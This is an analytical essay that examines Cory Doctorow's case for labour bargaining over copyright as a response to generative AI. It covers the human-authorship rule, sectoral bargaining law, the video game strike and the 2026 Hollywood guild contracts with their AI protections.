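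The collective licensing proposal fits badly with Doctorow's legal argument. If training is fair use, AI companies don't need a licence, so Congress would first have to create the kind of right he considers dangerous to search engines and scholarship. Creators also tend to lose the power to refuse under collective schemes. A musician can't keep a released song off an internet radio station that pays the standard rate, and a similar scheme for AI would disappoint authors who want to say no.

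### No human, no copyright

The rule on AI output that Doctorow praises most is that only work created by a human can have a copyright in the United States. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule after the Copyright Office refused to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled against him in August 2023, during the strikes.

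Doctorow immediately called the ruling "a gigantic piece of leverage" for the strikers. A studio that replaced its writers and actors with software would have no copyright in the film, so anyone could copy it, sell it or base a sequel on it. He thought executives loved copyright more than they hated paying people, so they would keep paying writers and actors.

An appeals court upheld Howell's decision in 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. Doctorow wrote the next day that the justices had "cemented" the rule. That is an overstatement, because a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. According to ArtsJournal's *The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP* (2026), the case was also unusually easy because Thaler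 had conceded that no human was involved. Most artists who use AI do some of the work themselves.

In the same essay, Doctorow explained that he trusts this rule more than a training right because the public-domain status of AI output is "a legal fact, not a legal right". A studio therefore can't make a writer hand it over as a condition of getting the job.

### How much human work does a studio need?

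The rule has a gap because a studio can add people after the AI has done most of the work. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office takes the position that prompts alone don't currently give a user enough control to count as the author of the result. But a person can own their creative changes to AI output, or their creative selection or arrangement of it, according to the summary in NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*.

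Doctorow (2026) wrote in *Formalities* that if someone generates a novel with AI and rewrites some of its sentences, copyright covers only the rewritten sentences, and anyone can copy the rest. Choosing the best of many AI images earns only a "thin" copyright that is hard to defend. He argued in March that this thwarts a studio that wants an AI script with a cheap human "polish", because the studio would own only the polish.

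In practice, the studio may be safer than the rule against copyrighting AI output suggests. Doctorow himself asks how anyone else could tell which parts of a script a human wrote. A rival who copied it without knowing would risk copying protected lines, which may deter most rivals. A film also has its own copyright if people direct, shoot and edit it, even when a chatbot wrote the dialogue. And a studio that generates a new Spider-Man script still owns or licenses Spider-Man. The rule therefore does most to discourage films made entirely by AI with new characters, and much less to discourage replacing only the writers. For a guild writer, the contract is the better protection, because it requires the studio to pay the full fee for polishing a chatbot's script.

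GitHub has already used AI to rebuild a commercial product, despite the doubtful copyright in AI-written code. A software company can keep its code secret and charge for access to the running program, so it may lose little if the code has no copyright. But a studio has to show its film to the public, who could then copy it. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes social media users who respond to popular AI videos by announcing that they will copy them because nobody owns them.

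## Can other workers bargain over AI as the Hollywood guilds did?

Doctorow thinks creative workers who want a new law should ask for stronger bargaining rights. Four days into the writers' strike, he was already presenting the film unions as a model in *Hollywood is the single best example of mature labor power in America* (2023), because they "create stable careers" as well as raising wages.

In June 2024, Doctorow complained that copyright campaigns treat artists as "LLCs with MFAs", meaning small companies with arts degrees that negotiate with bigger companies. He argued that artists who see themselves as workers have allies in everyone whose pay or conditions AI threatens, while artists who campaign for copyright end up helping their own bosses sue other corporations. The technology writer Molly White reposted his remarks.

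In his 2026 Guardian essay, *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Doctorow argues that the writers won because they could bargain with every major studio at once. Most American workers can't, and he blames the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which he says outlawed sectoral bargaining. He wants artists to join other workers in campaigning to restore that right. He told Red Pepper that truck drivers, data entry clerks and translators might not care about copyright, but that sectoral bargaining could protect their jobs too.

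Bargaining with all the employers together has an advantage, because each may resist a demand less when its competitors have to meet it too. If Netflix alone had to pay a full fee for rewriting a chatbot's draft, its rivals could make shows more cheaply, so Netflix would fight the rule hard. In *A New Look at NLRB Policy on Multiemployer Bargaining*, the law professor Willborn (1982) described the traditional union goal as "taking wages out of competition".

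### What did the Taft-Hartley Act ban?

Doctorow's legal history is mostly wrong. A policy brief from Indiana University traces company-by-company bargaining to the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, twelve years before Taft-Hartley. The act replaced a short-lived system of sectoral bargaining under a 1933 law. Employers could still choose to bargain as a group, and in 1938 the National Labor Relations Board approved a bargaining unit covering many shipowners.

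Willborn recounts that the original House bill in 1947 would have prohibited almost all bargaining between unions and groups of employers, even when the employers agreed to it. The Senate wanted to prohibit it only when employers were forced into it. The final act followed the Senate and made it illegal for a union to force an employer to join an employers' organisation. In 1957 the Supreme Court said the NLRB should go on approving bargaining units with several employers, and pointed out that Congress had declined to outlaw them. By 1978, about 42% of union contracts covering 1,000 or more workers were with more than one employer.

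The AMPTP is a group of this kind. Doctorow told Red Pepper that the writers had relied on "an appendage to US labor law" for movie studio employees, but the writers bargain under the same act as most other private-sector workers. East Coast dockworkers, who also bargain with an alliance of employers, struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Their contract bans fully automated terminals.

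Taft-Hartley did make it harder to build this kind of power. A union can't strike to make a company join the group. The act also banned secondary boycotts, as the NLRB's *1947 Taft-Hartley Substantive Provisions* explains. Writers in a dispute with a studio, for example, can't picket a cinema chain to make it drop the studio's films. OnLabor's *Collective Bargaining as We Know It Can Still Work* concludes that the law makes sectoral bargaining "extraordinarily difficult", although a few campaigns, such as Justice for Janitors, have achieved it in particular areas. Doctorow's claim would be more accurate if it said that American workers may bargain with a whole industry only if the employers agree.

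Some employers have good reasons to agree to a shared contract. Willborn quotes a construction contractor who could call the union hall for 100 pipefitters and send them back when the work ran out. Studios also hire people for one project at a time, and a shared contract lets those people keep a pension and health plan as they move between companies. But Willborn notes that employers are less willing when the union represents only a small part of the market or when the employers face foreign competitors. Translation has both problems, since a client can easily send the work to a freelancer abroad. Repealing Taft-Hartley would therefore do little for translators, who would need a law that made employers take part.

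### A law that binds the whole industry

Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy has drafted a *Model State Sectoral Bargaining Law*. Under it, workers would ask a state board to recognise their industry as a bargaining sector. Their union would then negotiate with the employers, and the contract would bind every employer in the sector. Jennifer Abruzzo, the NLRB general counsel whom President Trump dismissed, helped with the draft. The *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026) says the two sides would have to bargain over technology and job displacement, and that the law would cover workers "regardless of how they are classified".

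The main obstacle is federal law. For now, states could apply the model only to workers the NLRA doesn't cover. Of Doctorow's examples, a truck driver working as an independent contractor might benefit, but a data entry clerk employed by an insurance company would not. The Center also suggests "trigger laws", which would take effect for other workers if the NLRA's protections stopped applying.

Doctorow expects other workers to be allies in this campaign, but the unions are divided. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, stopped a Connecticut bill that would have introduced a form of sectoral bargaining for gig workers, according to *Sectoral bargaining is bad for workers and the American economy*, an opinion piece in The Hill. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that sectoral bargaining usually raises union membership, and cites Sweden and Belgium among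 its examples. But unions in some countries also help deliver government benefits, which gives workers another reason to join, so membership abroad is weak evidence of what changing bargaining law alone would do in America.

A smaller change might come through the courts. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that an employer may have to bargain with a union before subcontracting its members' work. Kyriakoudes argues in *Securing Workers' Futures* (2024) that replacing union members with AI is similar. Requiring employers to bargain over AI in this way would help workers who already have a union. Employers would not have to reach an agreement, however, and could usually go ahead after a genuine deadlock.

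### Why can't novelists do the same?

Novelists and freelance illustrators have a more basic problem, because bargaining together could be illegal for them. Doctorow complains that copyright campaigners treat artists as small businesses, but the law treats many of them that way too. The Authors Guild's *Collective Bargaining* explains that freelancers count as independent contractors, and therefore as businesses competing with one another. If 500 novelists agreed to refuse any contract with an AI training clause, or to charge at least $5,000 for one, a court could treat the agreement as a boycott or price-fixing. It could then hold them liable under antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from conspiring against their customers.

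Screenwriters avoid this because they are employees, even if a job lasts only a few weeks, but they give up their copyright in exchange. The Authors Guild has drafted an amendment to the NLRA that would let "professional freelance creators" bargain together without becoming employees and losing their copyrights. It has also drafted an exemption from antitrust law. The Guild's *Creators Request Collective Bargaining Rights* made a similar request to federal regulators in 2021 on behalf of a coalition that included illustrators, photographers and songwriters.

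The courts have given freelancers limited scope to bargain collectively. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that jockeys in Puerto Rico could strike over pay without breaking antitrust law, even if they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about the price of their labour. An illustrator whom a magazine pays by the day might be able to use the same argument. A novelist who licenses a finished book would find it harder, because the publisher could say that it is buying rights in a product.

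Most book authors therefore cannot yet follow Doctorow's advice. They can lobby together for the right to bargain, as he recommends, but until they get it, any refusal to sign AI clauses is safest made individually, and he thinks publishers can ignore individual refusals. The Authors Guild's campaign weakens his presentation of copyright and labour rights as alternatives, since its members want both.

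### The video game strike

Video game performers, Doctorow's example of workers who had to sign away control over AI training, tested his argument more directly. They went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI. The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025) reported that their union had spent nearly three years trying to get a new contract. According to the International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*, the strike lasted 320 days. That is longer than the 2023 writers' and film actors' strikes combined. In July 2025, 95% of those voting approved the contract.

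*New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, sets out the AI terms. As in the film contract, a company needs consent to use a performer's digital replica, must describe the planned use and must pay for work the replica does in the performer's place. It must also report how it has used the replica. PC Gamer's *The videogame voice actors' strike officially ends as performers ratify agreement* adds that performers can suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike. Without this right, a company could have kept working through a strike by using voices it had already copied.

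This supports Doctorow's view that workers can win protections together that they couldn't secure alone. But the contract covers a replica only if it is "objectively identifiable" as the performer, so a company that blended many recordings into an unrecognisable voice could argue that it hadn't replicated anyone. The length of the strike also suggests that game performers had less power than film actors, perhaps because a game company can delay recording for months while programmers and artists keep working.

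### The 2026 contracts

The film and television contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and neither guild went on strike. Ulaby (2026) reported in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* that the writers reached a deal after less than a month of talks. Members approved it in April by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). A little over half as many people voted as in 2023, and the share voting no rose from about 1% to almost 10%.

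According to the WGA summary, the contract keeps all the 2023 AI protections and adds one on training. If a company licenses writers' scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. If Disney sold such a licence for $100 million, the guild could ask for a share and Disney could refuse. A studio that trained its own model might not have to give notice, because it wouldn't be licensing the scripts to anyone. The new protection was a small gain compared with the ban on training that the guild had demanded in 2023.

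The actors got more. Their contract took effect in July after 91.42% of voters approved it, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported turnout of about 19%, half the 2023 figure.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several changes that close gaps in the 2023 terms. A producer that uses a replica it didn't create as part of the actor's employment must now pay at least the day rate. From July 2027, new productions will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. Producers also can't use replicas during a strike if the actor would have had the right to refuse the work. The actors got much the same right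 as the writers to notice and discussion of AI training, but only when a producer sells a licence to a company outside its own corporate group.

The new rule on synthetic performers is stricter but vague. A producer who wants an AI-generated stuntman to fall from a burning building, for example, must notify the union, bargain, and show that the character brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. Nobody has defined that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The danger of the stunt alone may not be enough, since a digital replica of a paid union member could perform it. If the two sides disagree, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and these can exceed what a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty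 will deter producers.

The studios refused a simpler rule. Before the talks, people expected the union to propose that producers who used a synthetic performer pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned. The proposal was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Like the writers' rule on AI drafts, it would have removed the saving from using AI. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The companies had given a similar reason in 2023 for refusing to limit AI writing.

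Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, so neither guild is due to renegotiate its AI terms until 2030, and AI could overtake those terms before then. The studios proposed the extra year to the actors, citing stability. The guilds did keep and extend what they had won without another strike, perhaps because the studios remembered the last one. But The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* described the writers' summary as fairly light on AI and the industry as still looking worn down from 2023.

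### Has the model spread, or saved jobs?

Researchers and labour experts have also seen lessons for other workers in the writers' deal. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) called it a "remarkable victory" that mattered for all workers. Tech Policy Press' *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI* praised it for letting skilled workers choose which parts of their work to automate, though a writer also needs the company's permission. Harvard labour expert Sharon Block was more measured. In Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law labor expert Sharon Block on the Hollywood writers strike*, she said unions were becoming more experienced at bargaining over technology, and mentioned an earlier Boston hotel strike in which automated check-in was an issue.

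AI protections have spread most clearly within SAG-AFTRA. Besides the video game contract, the union won rules on consent and payment for AI in advertising in its 2025 commercials contracts. These gains are useful, but an established union won them from employers that already recognised it, so they don't show that translators or data entry clerks could do the same.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the AI terms work. Unions and companies often settle contract disputes privately, so a lack of public cases could mean that studios are obeying the rules or that nobody has caught them breaking the rules. After the 2026 vote, Tom Fontana, president of the WGA's eastern branch, said the guilds would turn to "the core work of enforcing the MBA".

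The contract hasn't kept writers' employment steady. The WGA's western branch counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than the season before. The strike took up part of that season, and studios were already cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming, so AI probably explains little of the fall. Nobody can say how many jobs Article 72 saved without knowing how many writers studios would have replaced under the old contract.

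The job losses also left the guild with less to trade for stronger AI terms, because it was trying to rescue its health fund. With fewer writers working, less money went into the fund while medical costs were rising fast. The WGA made the fund a key focus of the 2026 talks and won a projected $280 million in new company contributions over four years, but members also accepted higher premiums and stricter eligibility rules.

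Mergers could weaken the guilds further. When Skydance took over Paramount in 2025, the combined company had to honour the union contracts, but those contracts didn't require it to order as many shows as the two had ordered separately. Some productions also aren't covered by the full terms. If an AMPTP company makes micro-dramas, which are short serials for phones, actors negotiate their own rates. The union can ask for talks once a company goes beyond experiments, but if the talks fail, the union gets only the right to publish advice for actors negotiating alone. A producer that has signed no union contract doesn't have to hold those talks.

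Most American workers are in an even weaker position. In 2024 only about one in ten belonged to a union, and about one in seventeen in private companies. The Hollywood guilds already had contracts with the main studios when ChatGPT appeared, so they could start with a demand about AI, while most data entry clerks would first have to unionize.
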